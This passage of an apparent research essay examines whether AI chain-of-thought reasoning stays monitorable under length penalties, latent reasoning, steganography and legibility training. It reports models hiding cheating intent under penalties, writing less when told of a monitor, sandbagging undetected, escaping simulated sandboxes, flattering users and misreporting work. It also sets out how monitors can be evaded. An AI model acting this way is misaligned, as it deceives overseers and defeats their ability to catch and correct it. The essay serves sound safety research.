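A feature of the text should make a monitor more confident that a run is honest only if that feature is more common in honest runs than in dishonest ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs involve misconduct, and the CoT looks like a standard worked solution in 95% of the honest runs and 90% of the dishonest ones. Then 855 honest runs and 90 dishonest ones look familiar. A monitor that sees one of these runs should lower its estimate of the probability of misconduct only from 10% to about 9.5%.

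In this example, an unfamiliar-looking CoT would be more informative. It would occur in 45 honest runs and 10 dishonest ones, raising the risk of dishonesty to about 18%. That may justify closer inspection, but most such runs would still be honest.

A check of the content can lower the risk much more. If 95% of honest runs and only 20% of dishonest ones passed it, a pass would lower the risk to about 2.3%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for familiar wording. But the swapped maze logs and the false vulnerability report both had the right form, and only a comparison with the maze or the code exposed them.

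Familiar wording is therefore useful mainly because it makes such checks easier. A monitor that recognizes the school method can redo each line of a sum. This supports premise 3 when the monitor is looking for errors in the steps, but much less when it is looking for what caused the answer. Bürger and colleagues found that the CoTs left out the influence of a patient's sex, and checking the laboratory values would not have revealed it.

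A monitor can detect errors when it can test the steps or the result, and this is sometimes possible even when the reasoning is novel. For example, people could check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture before anyone had explained it.

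## Shortened and concealed reasoning

A monitor can only check the steps visible to it. A model may leave steps out, carry them out without putting them into words (latent reasoning), or hide information in ordinary-looking text (steganography).

The model that counted the days from 3 March to 20 May could shorten its reasoning to "28 + 30 + 20 = 78". The text would still be legible, but it would lose some coverage because the reader has to work out where the three numbers come from. It would also lose the remark about the note. With latent reasoning, there may be no text between the question and the answer, which leaves no wording to judge and no coverage. With steganography, the model could write out the whole count clearly and hide a second message in it. A grader would miss the message and give the text full marks for legibility and coverage, since a reader can follow the count to 78.

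### Leaving steps out

Developers have a reason to want short chains of thought, since every token takes computing time. One way to get them is to subtract a penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning:

*r* = *c* − λ*L*.

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. Suppose λ is 0.0001, and the model is right 98% of the time when it writes 3,000 tokens and 90% when it writes 1,000. The average reward is 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68 for the long version and 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for the short one. Training therefore favours the short version, although it is wrong more often.

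Every sentence uses tokens, but only some help produce the answer. The remark that the note also gives 78 doesn't improve the count, so we expect a length penalty to remove it early, even though monitoring depends on it. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* raises the separate concern that length control may push models into dense wording that people struggle to understand.

The measured effects are milder than these arguments suggest. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that monitorability mostly survived shortening unless the compression was very heavy, and Xiong and colleagues got better scores with a tighter length limit. Perhaps moderate pressure mainly removes repetition, and heavier pressure starts to remove content. Compression can certainly reduce monitorability, and it was one of three causes of such reductions that Bakker and Anwar (2026) tried to counteract with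 further training in *Monitorability Is Trainable*.

A missing step also matters less when the reader can fill it in. For 23 × 14, a model using the school method might write only "92 + 230 = 322", and most readers will see that 92 is 23 × 4 and 230 is 23 × 10. With Karatsuba's method it might write "2, 12, 25, so 322", which means little to anyone who doesn't know the method. A model can probably leave out more steps when a procedure is familiar, but each omission makes the reasoning harder to follow when the procedure is new to the reader. The experiments on length did not separate these two effects. Even a reader who knows the procedure well can't use it to fill in a motive the model left out.

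Newer models may write less just because they need less text, as GPT-6 Astra does. In results OpenAI published with the model, AISI found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally understand it, but phrases with no clear meaning are more common, and AISI expects that context would explain only some of them. Preliminary evidence suggests that the reasoning may become less legible late in a long task.

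Wording also accounts for some of the loss. On a test that models can pass only by cheating, a monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol even when their CoTs were equally short. OpenAI attributes this mostly to the monitor's threshold for calling reasoning suspicious, and partly to mild euphemism. Astra tended to describe its workaround as normal modularization, the routine practice of dividing a program into parts, while Sol more openly described bypassing a restriction. Astra's wording gave the monitor less information about the cheating.

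### Feeding states back instead of words

To write a token, a model first computes a hidden state, the list of numbers that comes out of its top layer. It uses the state to choose a token, and the next pass starts from that token. Latent reasoning leaves out the choice. In the notation of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), if *h*_*t* is the hidden state at step *t*, the next input is

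*e*_(*t*+1) = *g*(*h*_*t*),

where *g* either leaves the state as it is or applies an adjustment learned in training. The model repeats this a set number of times and then returns to words for its answer.

A model loses information when it chooses a word. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), this may include other plausible next steps or doubt about which one is right. Suppose a model navigating a maze gives "left" a probability of 55% and "right" 45%. If it writes "left", the next pass starts from that word alone, although its upper layers can still draw on earlier internal results. If the model feeds back its hidden state instead of a word, the next pass can start with both options.

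A hidden state can hold far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 65,536 bits, though no model could use all of them reliably.

Feeding the state back also gets around the limit on dependent steps, because the output of the top layer returns to the bottom. The 60-layer network that could fit six of its twelve calculations into one pass could do the other six in a second pass, and a monitor would see only the final 78. (Recurrent depth is different: it repeats some layers within a pass.)

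Researchers have built small models that work this way. Coconut starts with a model that writes its steps and replaces them with latent states in stages. CODI trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into such states. Hao and colleagues, who introduced Coconut, found that it beat written reasoning on a logic task that required planning but did worse on grade-school arithmetic. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, describes compressing a CoT without losing its value for solving problems as a major ability of these methods, though the arithmetic result shows that they don't always achieve it.

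It is also unclear what the latent states do. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes a popular hypothesis that a single state can hold several lines of reasoning, so that a series of states works like a search along many routes at once. To test such ideas, researchers have to alter the states and see what changes, as *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) did with Coconut. *The Weight of Silence* argues from causal evidence in chess that the trained parameters matter more than the latent scratchpad. If that holds more widely, a monitor that could read the states might still miss much of the reasoning.

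*Ulterior Motives* (2026), which looks for misaligned reasoning inside models of this kind, attributes both their efficiency and their danger to latent states that have no inherent meaning in words. This is as true of school arithmetic as of a new proof, so reasoning can be latent whether it is familiar or novel. Familiar procedures may even disappear from the text first, since Coconut and CODI both learn from reasoning that a model could already write down.

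Reasoning that people can't read because it never becomes language is often called "neuralese". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains the fear that competition will push companies towards it because plain English is an inefficient way for a model to communicate with itself. OpenAI denies that Astra uses neuralese.

### Control over the chain of thought

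A model that reasons in words may still be able to choose which parts of its reasoning to show. Low scores for CoT controllability reassure overseers, because a model that can't keep a word out of its CoT when asked will probably struggle to hide a plan.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their CoTs, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. It used more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with one such instruction. Across 13 models, only 0.1% to 15.4% of CoTs complied. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised compliance with the instructions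 used in the search, but helped much less with new kinds.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and longer reasoning reduced that control. Reinforcement learning cut one small model's control score by more than 90%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that harder tasks also lowered the scores. If novel reasoning tends to be long and difficult, models should find it harder to disguise than routine work, contrary to the familiarity hypothesis. But these experiments varied length and difficulty, not novelty.

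By September, models had become much better at controlling their CoTs. Among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra complied with instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The comparison needs CoTs of similar length because Astra writes shorter ones, which are easier to control. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. In a separate test, AISI found compliance of 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The measured levels differ between the two tests, but both show a large increase from Sol to Astra.

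The earlier trend with training also reversed. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, so the March result was a poor predictor of the effect of more training.

Length still gives some protection. If Astra were equally likely to fail to comply in every stretch of 1,000 tokens, its 60.9% compliance over one stretch would drop to about 8% over five. The real decline may be slower, since OpenAI also saw Astra write very long CoTs that met complex conditions. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in the research behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

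A model can control how its CoT reads without concealing its reasoning, as two of OpenAI's examples show. In the first, Astra was told to alternate capital and small letters, and it wrote out a physics calculation that looks odd but is easy to follow. In the second, it was told to think about anything except a history question. It described a sunlit desk and a mug, then answered the question correctly. The second CoT has no coverage, but the answer was only a name, which Astra could recall without writing anything, so the description of the desk probably concealed no reasoning.

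### Saying less when watched

A model can use such control to leave out reasoning that would reveal what it is doing. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy computer system and analyzed only the successful attacks. When researchers did not mention monitoring in the prompt, a monitor that read only the CoT caught all of these attacks. When they told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote a much shorter CoT and the monitor caught substantially fewer. Some successful attacks had no CoT. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

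Actions are less revealing when the misconduct is deliberate underperformance. In another test, OpenAI told models to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Mentioning a monitor made little difference. But when the prompt told Astra to avoid detection, a CoT monitor looking for deliberate underperformance flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had answered wrong on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which has access to the whole record, caught almost none from either model. A deliberate wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake, and choosing one takes hardly any reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly.

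AISI's tests also suggest that simple misconduct is easier to hide than complex misconduct. AISI tested whether models could break out of a simulated restricted environment undetected by a monitor that had access only to their actions. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off.

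### Steganography

Steganography would reverse the familiarity hypothesis by making familiar-looking reasoning harder to monitor. Strange wording attracts attention, so a hidden message is safest in text that looks routine. A monitor that treated familiar wording as a sign of safety would be the easiest to fool.

For the same reason, the fact that nobody has noticed steganography in a model's everyday reasoning is weak evidence that there is none. OpenAI ran a more informative test, in which it gave Astra secret mathematics problems during software work. The researchers knew the answers, so they could tell whether Astra had solved a problem. If Astra had solved one without the monitor flagging it, they would have known that it had hidden its reasoning, even if they could not find that reasoning in the text. This never happened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) infers that the risk of evasion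 may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

The result is good evidence that Astra, when prompted, could not hide long mathematical reasoning of this kind from a monitor that was looking for it. It is weaker evidence about monitors in ordinary use, which aren't told what the secret task is. Irrelevant mathematics also stands out in a programming task, while reasoning about how to damage a program may closely resemble reasoning about how to repair it.

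OpenAI's inference also assumes that if a model needs a CoT to misbehave, that CoT must be incriminating. Suppose a model plants a flaw in a payroll program. It may need thousands of tokens to work out how the program calculates tax, and every sentence could appear in an honest review. Only the decision about where to put the flaw would give it away, and the model might make that decision in a single step without writing it down. It would not need steganography, because the reasoning it has to write down would already look innocent. Bürger and colleagues found something similar in harmless tasks, where a model needed its CoT to reach a diagnosis but almost never gave the patient's sex as a reason.

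The researchers also instructed Astra to hide its reasoning but did not train it to. A model that learned to hide its reasoning during training, for instance because developers penalised what its CoT revealed, might be better at it.

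## What legibility costs in capability

Developers could respond to drift and shortened reasoning by training models to write readably. Premise 5 is that such models would solve fewer problems.

Legibility pressure is any training that rewards readable reasoning or penalises unreadable reasoning. It could lower a model's accuracy, or leave accuracy unchanged but require more computation, for example because the model has to write more. It could also teach the model to keep its text presentable while leaving out what overseers wanted to see. Premise 5 is about accuracy, but extra computation limits what a developer can afford, and concealment defeats the purpose of having readable text.

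The premise is trivially true in one sense, because readable models are a subset of all models, so the best readable model cannot outperform the best model overall. The important questions are how large the gap is and whether it affects real training, which never finds the best possible model.

### A limit on drift limits reward

Sullivan and Koller's mathematical argument for the premise is their third theorem. (The first two were that RLVR permits unlimited language drift and supervised fine-tuning does not.) Let B(ε) be the set of all models whose drift is at most ε, and R(π) the average reward of the model π. For every limit ε there is a looser limit δ such that

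max R(π) over B(δ) > max R(π) over B(ε).

In other words, however loose the limit on drift is, loosening it further allows a higher reward.

The proof starts with an ideal model that always gives the answer most likely to be marked correct, so every other answer has zero probability. People sometimes give those other answers, and drift is infinite when a model gives zero probability to something people write, so the ideal model is outside every limit. A mixture that behaves like the best model within some limit 99% of the time and like the ideal model 1% of the time earns more reward than that best model. No model within the limit can do that, so the mixture must be outside it. But the mixture's drift is still finite, so a looser limit would include it.

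Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept increasing drift to keep advancing the most capable models with RLVR. Their proof is sound, but it doesn't constrain how the chain of thought reads. The ideal model only has to give the right answer, and it can write anything beforehand, including exactly what a person would write.

### Certainty counts as drift

Suppose a question has two possible answers and that people, whatever reasoning they write down, go on to give the right one 60% of the time. A model writes the same CoTs as people do, with the same frequencies, but gives the right answer 99% of the time. Its drift is

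0.6 · ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.01) ≈ 1.18 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the model's accuracy rises to 99.9%, its drift rises to 2.09 nats, and at 100% it is infinite. Not one word of the reasoning has changed.

This happens because the definition covers the reasoning and the answer together. For any prompt, the divergence is the sum of two parts:

D(*P*(*z*, *y*) ‖ π(*z*, *y*)) = D(*P*(*z*) ‖ π(*z*)) + E_*z* [ D(*P*(*y* | *z*) ‖ π(*y* | *z*)) ].

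The first part is drift in the CoT *z*, and the second is drift in the answer *y* given the CoT, averaged over the CoTs people write. In the example, the first part is zero, so the second accounts for all 1.18 nats.

The theorem would fail if the limit applied only to drift in the CoT. A model could keep that drift at zero and still earn the highest possible reward, because the theorem allows any answer to follow any text. Real models often have to write out the right steps to reach the right answer, so restricting the text could well make them less accurate. But that loss would come from limits on what a model can compute in one pass, which the theorem doesn't include.

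In the same example, a developer who capped drift at 2.09 nats would give up only one right answer in a thousand. Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how steeply reward rises with drift, and that on some tasks a little drift may be enough for an acceptable reward. They have not tested the theorem experimentally either, though they plan to.

### Whether the text has changed its meaning

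Sullivan and Koller accept that all the drift in their theorem could come from the answers, but they argue that this is still language drift. Their example is a problem that people usually fail to solve, so human text about it is mostly wrong reasoning followed by wrong answers. If a model writes the same wrong reasoning but then gives right answers, they argue, the reasoning no longer means what it used to.

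They are right about that case, and it would be bad for oversight. Bakker and Anwar give a real example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5. On a competition problem, the model derived the fraction 27903/32768, then wrote that 27903 + 32768 = 237. The sum is wrong, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem, and Anthropic suspects that the model had memorised it. A monitor could read every line without learning where the answer came from.

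But the argument does not fit the example with two answers. People may reason soundly and make a mistake at the last step. If they follow "28 + 30 + 20" with 78 only 60% of the time, a model that does so 99% of the time is just better at adding and has not changed what the sum means.

The argument also omits a third possibility, that the model writes correct reasoning that few people find. Suppose 1% of people solve a problem, with a clear argument in plain English, and a model produces arguments like theirs 99% of the time. By Sullivan and Koller's definition, the model's drift is about 4.5 nats, much more than in the earlier example, although anyone who could follow those people's arguments could follow the model's. Karatsuba's multiplication method was an advance of this kind, since it was new but could be explained in familiar terms.

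So the theorem shows that a model that outperforms people must differ from them in what it writes or concludes, but not that its writing must be less readable. Evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### Keeping to one language

The best-known measurement of lost capability comes from DeepSeek. Its model R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought, so when the company trained R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. According to Sullivan and Koller, this made the text more readable but harmed performance. DeepSeek described the loss as slight.

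The loss has at least two possible explanations. Switching languages may help a model reason, which would support premise 5. Or the language reward may have weakened the training for correctness. When every attempt at a problem fails, all of them earn the same reward for correctness and differ only in the language reward, so training reinforces the attempt that kept most strictly to one language, including its mistakes. A smaller or better-timed language reward might have avoided this.

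It is also unclear how much DeepSeek's reward improved monitoring. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too. The reward helped human readers, but an AI monitor that knows both languages may be able to follow the mixed text without it.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

A developer can also improve monitorability by using more computation. Given Guan and colleagues' results on model size, it could replace a large model with an equally capable smaller one that is easier to monitor but has to reason for longer.

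A rough calculation shows how much extra computation this might take. A language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens. If a model with 20 billion parameters has to write 8,000 tokens to do equally well, it needs about 320 trillion, or 60% more. The user would probably also wait longer, since a model writes tokens one after another.

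Switching to a smaller model here leaves accuracy unchanged, so it does not support premise 5 as stated. But the switch works only when a smaller model can do the task. The problems that only the largest model can solve may be the ones most likely to need novel reasoning.

Plain wording does not always take more tokens. DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations saved none. Sullivan and Koller quote an example from a tool that translates the style of Anthropic's Claude models into ordinary English, in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes the shorter "Only owners can merge". Writing down steps that a large model could do internally adds more tokens than plain wording does.

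### Penalising bad thoughts

Pressure on what the CoT reveals has a different effect from pressure on its wording. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, where it often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests and wrote about doing so in its CoT. They then penalised CoTs in which a monitor found an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model continued to cheat but hid its intentions, so the monitor could no longer detect the cheating.

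Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and a flag from the monitor subtracts 0.5. The model can solve the task honestly 30% of the time, which earns 0.3 on average. Cheating openly always passes the tests but gets flagged, so it earns 0.5. Cheating without writing about it avoids the flag and earns the full 1. If the penalty rose to 0.9, open cheating would earn less than honesty, but silent cheating would still earn the most.

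Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on the CoT, even though this means giving up some immediate improvement in behaviour. They called this sacrifice a "monitorability tax".

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly) mistakenly reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

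The model discussed shortcuts less openly as the run went on, with related terms becoming 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% drop in suspicious words makes the change look better than it was. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features that indicate them did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 were open and 11 silent. By the end there would be 126, with 80 open and 46 silent. Open shortcuts would have fallen by only a tenth, while silent ones would have quadrupled.

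In a comparable run after Google stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the earlier run. It does not show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which models can learn during training anyway. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

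Penalising only a model's final output may still make its CoT harder to monitor. In small experiments for the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated. The model stopped mentioning the cheating in its CoT too, even though it was relevant to the task. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two reasons. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may start writing its CoT in the same way. Also, because later tokens depend on earlier ones, a safe-looking CoT can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces that CoT. The paper also introduces two countermeasures that improve the balance between monitorability and task performance.

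Training discouraged these models from revealing something, which made them harder to oversee. This concealment is a real drawback, but it differs from the one in premise 5 because having to write clearly did not make the models less capable. A reward for keeping to one language does not directly encourage concealment, since a model can describe its cheating in English.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

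Bakker and Anwar, whose October study covers three kinds of damage to CoTs, tried to make reasoning more useful to monitors without penalising its content. They rewarded CoTs for being informative about the output that followed, as measured by mutual information.

Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model cheats on half of its programming tasks, so an overseer who knows only the task has one bit of uncertainty about whether it cheated. If the CoT discusses cheating equally often in honest and dishonest runs, reading it does not help, and the mutual information is 0. If the CoT discusses cheating exactly when the model cheats, reading it removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information is one bit. If the CoT discusses cheating in 90% of dishonest runs and 10% of honest runs, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

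To estimate this during training, the researchers have the model write several responses to the same prompt *x*. Response *i* consists of a CoT *z*_*i* and an output *o*_*i*, and there are *n* responses in all. The reward for each is

*r*_*i* = (1/|*o*_*i*|) · [ ln π(*o*_*i* | *x*, *z*_*i*) − ln( (1/*n*) Σ_*k* π(*o*_*i* | *x*, *z*_*k*) ) ],

where |*o*_*i*| is the length of the output in tokens. The formula compares the output's probability after its own CoT with its average probability after all the CoTs in the group. Suppose one of four outputs has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT, and of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the part in square brackets is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally probable after every CoT, the reward would be 0.

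Training concentrates on improving the less informative CoTs, because the reward stops rising once a CoT reaches the top quarter of its group. Training does not use a monitor, so the model does not learn which statements a particular monitor would miss.

High mutual information does not guarantee a readable CoT. A CoT could also carry one bit of information by discussing cheating exactly when the model is honest, or by using a private code. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, showed that monitoring requires some mutual information, but that a monitor may still fail to extract the information.

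Bakker and Anwar therefore also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given CoT. If a piece of reasoning led to the answer 78 before training, it should still lead to 78 afterwards. This addresses Sullivan and Koller's concern that text could keep its wording while its meaning shifts. The model can still choose different CoTs.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B to shorten its reasoning and then tried to repair the damage. They graded its CoTs for legibility and coverage on Emmons and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4, and took the geometric mean of the two grades. The table shows the results on GPQA and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with the looser of two limits on changes in meaning.

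| Version of the model | Median tokens, GPQA | Grade, GPQA | Correct, GPQA | Median tokens, AIME | Grade, AIME | Correct, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 | 3.79 | 50.4% | 2,646 | 3.87 | 77.9% |
| Original plus monitorability training | 1,269 | 3.84 | 49.6% | 3,331 | 3.88 | 80.8% |
| Shortened | 261 | 3.48 | 44.3% | 1,255 | 3.63 | 58.8% |
| Shortened plus monitorability training | 384 | 3.66 | 46.6% | 1,637 | 3.69 | 64.2% |

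These results show no sign that readable reasoning reduces accuracy. Shortening lowered both the grades and the accuracy, which fell by 19 percentage points on the AIME, and monitorability training restored part of each. For the original model, the small changes in accuracy may be noise, particularly on the AIME, which had only 60 problems. The training clearly increased computation, making the original model's CoTs 44% longer on GPQA and 26% longer on the AIME, while its grades, which were already high, hardly rose.

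In the next experiment, Bakker and Anwar first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems, rewarding it for passing visible tests and evading a monitor. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the visible tests but failed the full set. They selected a version that cheated in 86% of its attempts, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of that cheating. The table compares this version with the ones they trained to be more monitorable.

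| Version of the model | Attempts that cheated | Attempts that solved the problem | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitorability training | 86% | 11% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| With the limit on changes in meaning | 27% | 49% | 37% | 3.9% |
| Without the limit | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% |

With the limit, the model cheated less, solved more problems and was easier to monitor, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. In a third experiment, with a customer-service model that had learned to deny known product defects, the share of deception the monitor caught rose from 40% to 93%, and the model lied less often.

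The gains were smaller for models that had not been deliberately damaged. The researchers tested whether a monitor could predict from part of a CoT whether a model would respond safely to a harmful request. The average of one monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe responses rose from 64% to 75% on one benchmark and by about five points on two others. On a set of moral dilemmas, the training roughly doubled the length of another model's CoTs, which kept growing as training continued. Longer reasoning again seems to be the main drawback.

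The training did not clearly teach models to control their CoTs either. After adjusting for length, the shortened GPT-OSS model followed instructions about its CoT 6.1% of the time before monitorability training and 6.0% or 7.0% afterwards, depending on the limit. This is somewhat reassuring about concealment, but the test measured only whether the model could follow such instructions, not whether it would hide something unprompted.

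### Admitting to a hint

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write CoTs from which a reader can predict their behaviour. In the main version, the model answers a question twice, once with a hint in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, and once without. A second model, the simulator, reads the CoT written with the hint and predicts the model's answer without the hint. The CoT passes if the prediction is right.

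When a CoT fails, the model rewrites it to say how the hint affected the answer. The researchers then train the model towards rewrites that pass and away from the failed originals. In one example, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and suggested that it had not. After training, the model wrote that eating it was probably unacceptable, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and answered that it had not been wrong. The model was still flattering the user, but a monitor could now detect this.

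On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a monitor caught 87% of GPT-OSS 120B's hint-influenced answers after the training, up from 12% before, with false alarms below 3%. Accuracy usually fell by one or two percentage points. Hase and Potts did not reward correct answers and suspect that doing so would remove most of the loss. In a test on general exam questions, the average CoT went from 137 words to 133 with this method, while reinforcement learning without rewriting raised it to 187.

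This method puts pressure directly on the CoT, but the model can get as much reward for admitting that a hint influenced it as for accurately saying that the hint had no effect. It therefore gains nothing by hiding the influence. If developers also penalised it for following hints, hiding the influence could help it avoid the penalty.

The training made the model more open about some influences than others. The monitor's score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. (These scores are g-means, not g-mean².) When the researchers replaced hints with varied changes to the questions, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points, and on some sets the improvement came from more consistent answers rather than better CoTs. The method can get a model to disclose specific influences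 with little loss of capability, but developers have to know which influences to train for.

### Tasks beyond the base model

None of these experiments shows how much readable reasoning limits a model's capability when it has to learn something new. Hase and Potts used multiple-choice questions with known answers and did not train the model to solve them better. Bakker and Anwar did not reward correct answers in their monitorability training. When they gave the cheating Python model's new CoTs to its old version, the old version solved 48% of the problems, almost exactly as many as the new one. The old version could already write the correct programs when given an honest CoT, so the improvement did not require a new ability.

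Anwar and Bakker's earlier paper combined mutual information with RLVR, rewarding the model for both solving tasks and evading a monitor. This is closer to the test needed for premise 5, but the tasks were short Python problems, which are familiar to a model that has already learned to program. Xiong and colleagues also tracked monitorability during RLVR. Their instruction-following data improved it but substantially reduced task performance for one of two models. They did not establish whether either model had learned a new method.

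DeepSeek's language reward may be the closest case, since R1 was learning difficult mathematics and programming at the time. But the reported loss was in general performance, not on problems that the base model could never solve. It is also unclear how many such problems R1 learned to solve, because researchers dispute whether RLVR mostly sharpens existing abilities.

There is reason to expect legibility pressure to reduce capability more on such tasks. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and half of its successful chains of thought are readable. If training rewards every success, the chance of at least one reward in 1,000 attempts is 63%. If it rewards only readable successes, the chance falls to 39%. On a problem the model solves half the time, requiring readability lowers the chance of at least one reward in 16 attempts only from nearly 100% to 99%. The requirement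 therefore slows learning much more where successes are rare, even if readable reasoning works just as well once the model has found it.

Training in this example would take more computation, because the model would need more attempts to make up for the lost rewards. Starting with readable worked examples could reduce the extra computation, but Sullivan and Koller point out that such examples are hard to obtain for novel tasks. A developer with a fixed budget might have to stop training before the model learned the task, and the model would then be less accurate.

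To test whether readable reasoning takes more training or limits what a model can learn, researchers could train copies of one base model on problems it has failed to solve in thousands of attempts. They would reward only some of the copies for readable reasoning. If those copies caught up with more training, readability would only require more computation. If they stopped improving at a lower level even after much more training, that would be evidence for premise 5. The researchers would also have to give the models opportunities to cheat and check whether a monitor noticed, in case the readable copies had learned only to sound open.

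Researchers could test whether the model needs the odd wording to use its reasoning by translating a drifted chain of thought into plain English and having the model continue from the translation. If it reached the answer as often as it did from the original, and the translation added no steps, the model would not have needed the odd wording for that. It might still have needed the freedom to write that way to discover the method, which only the training experiment could show.
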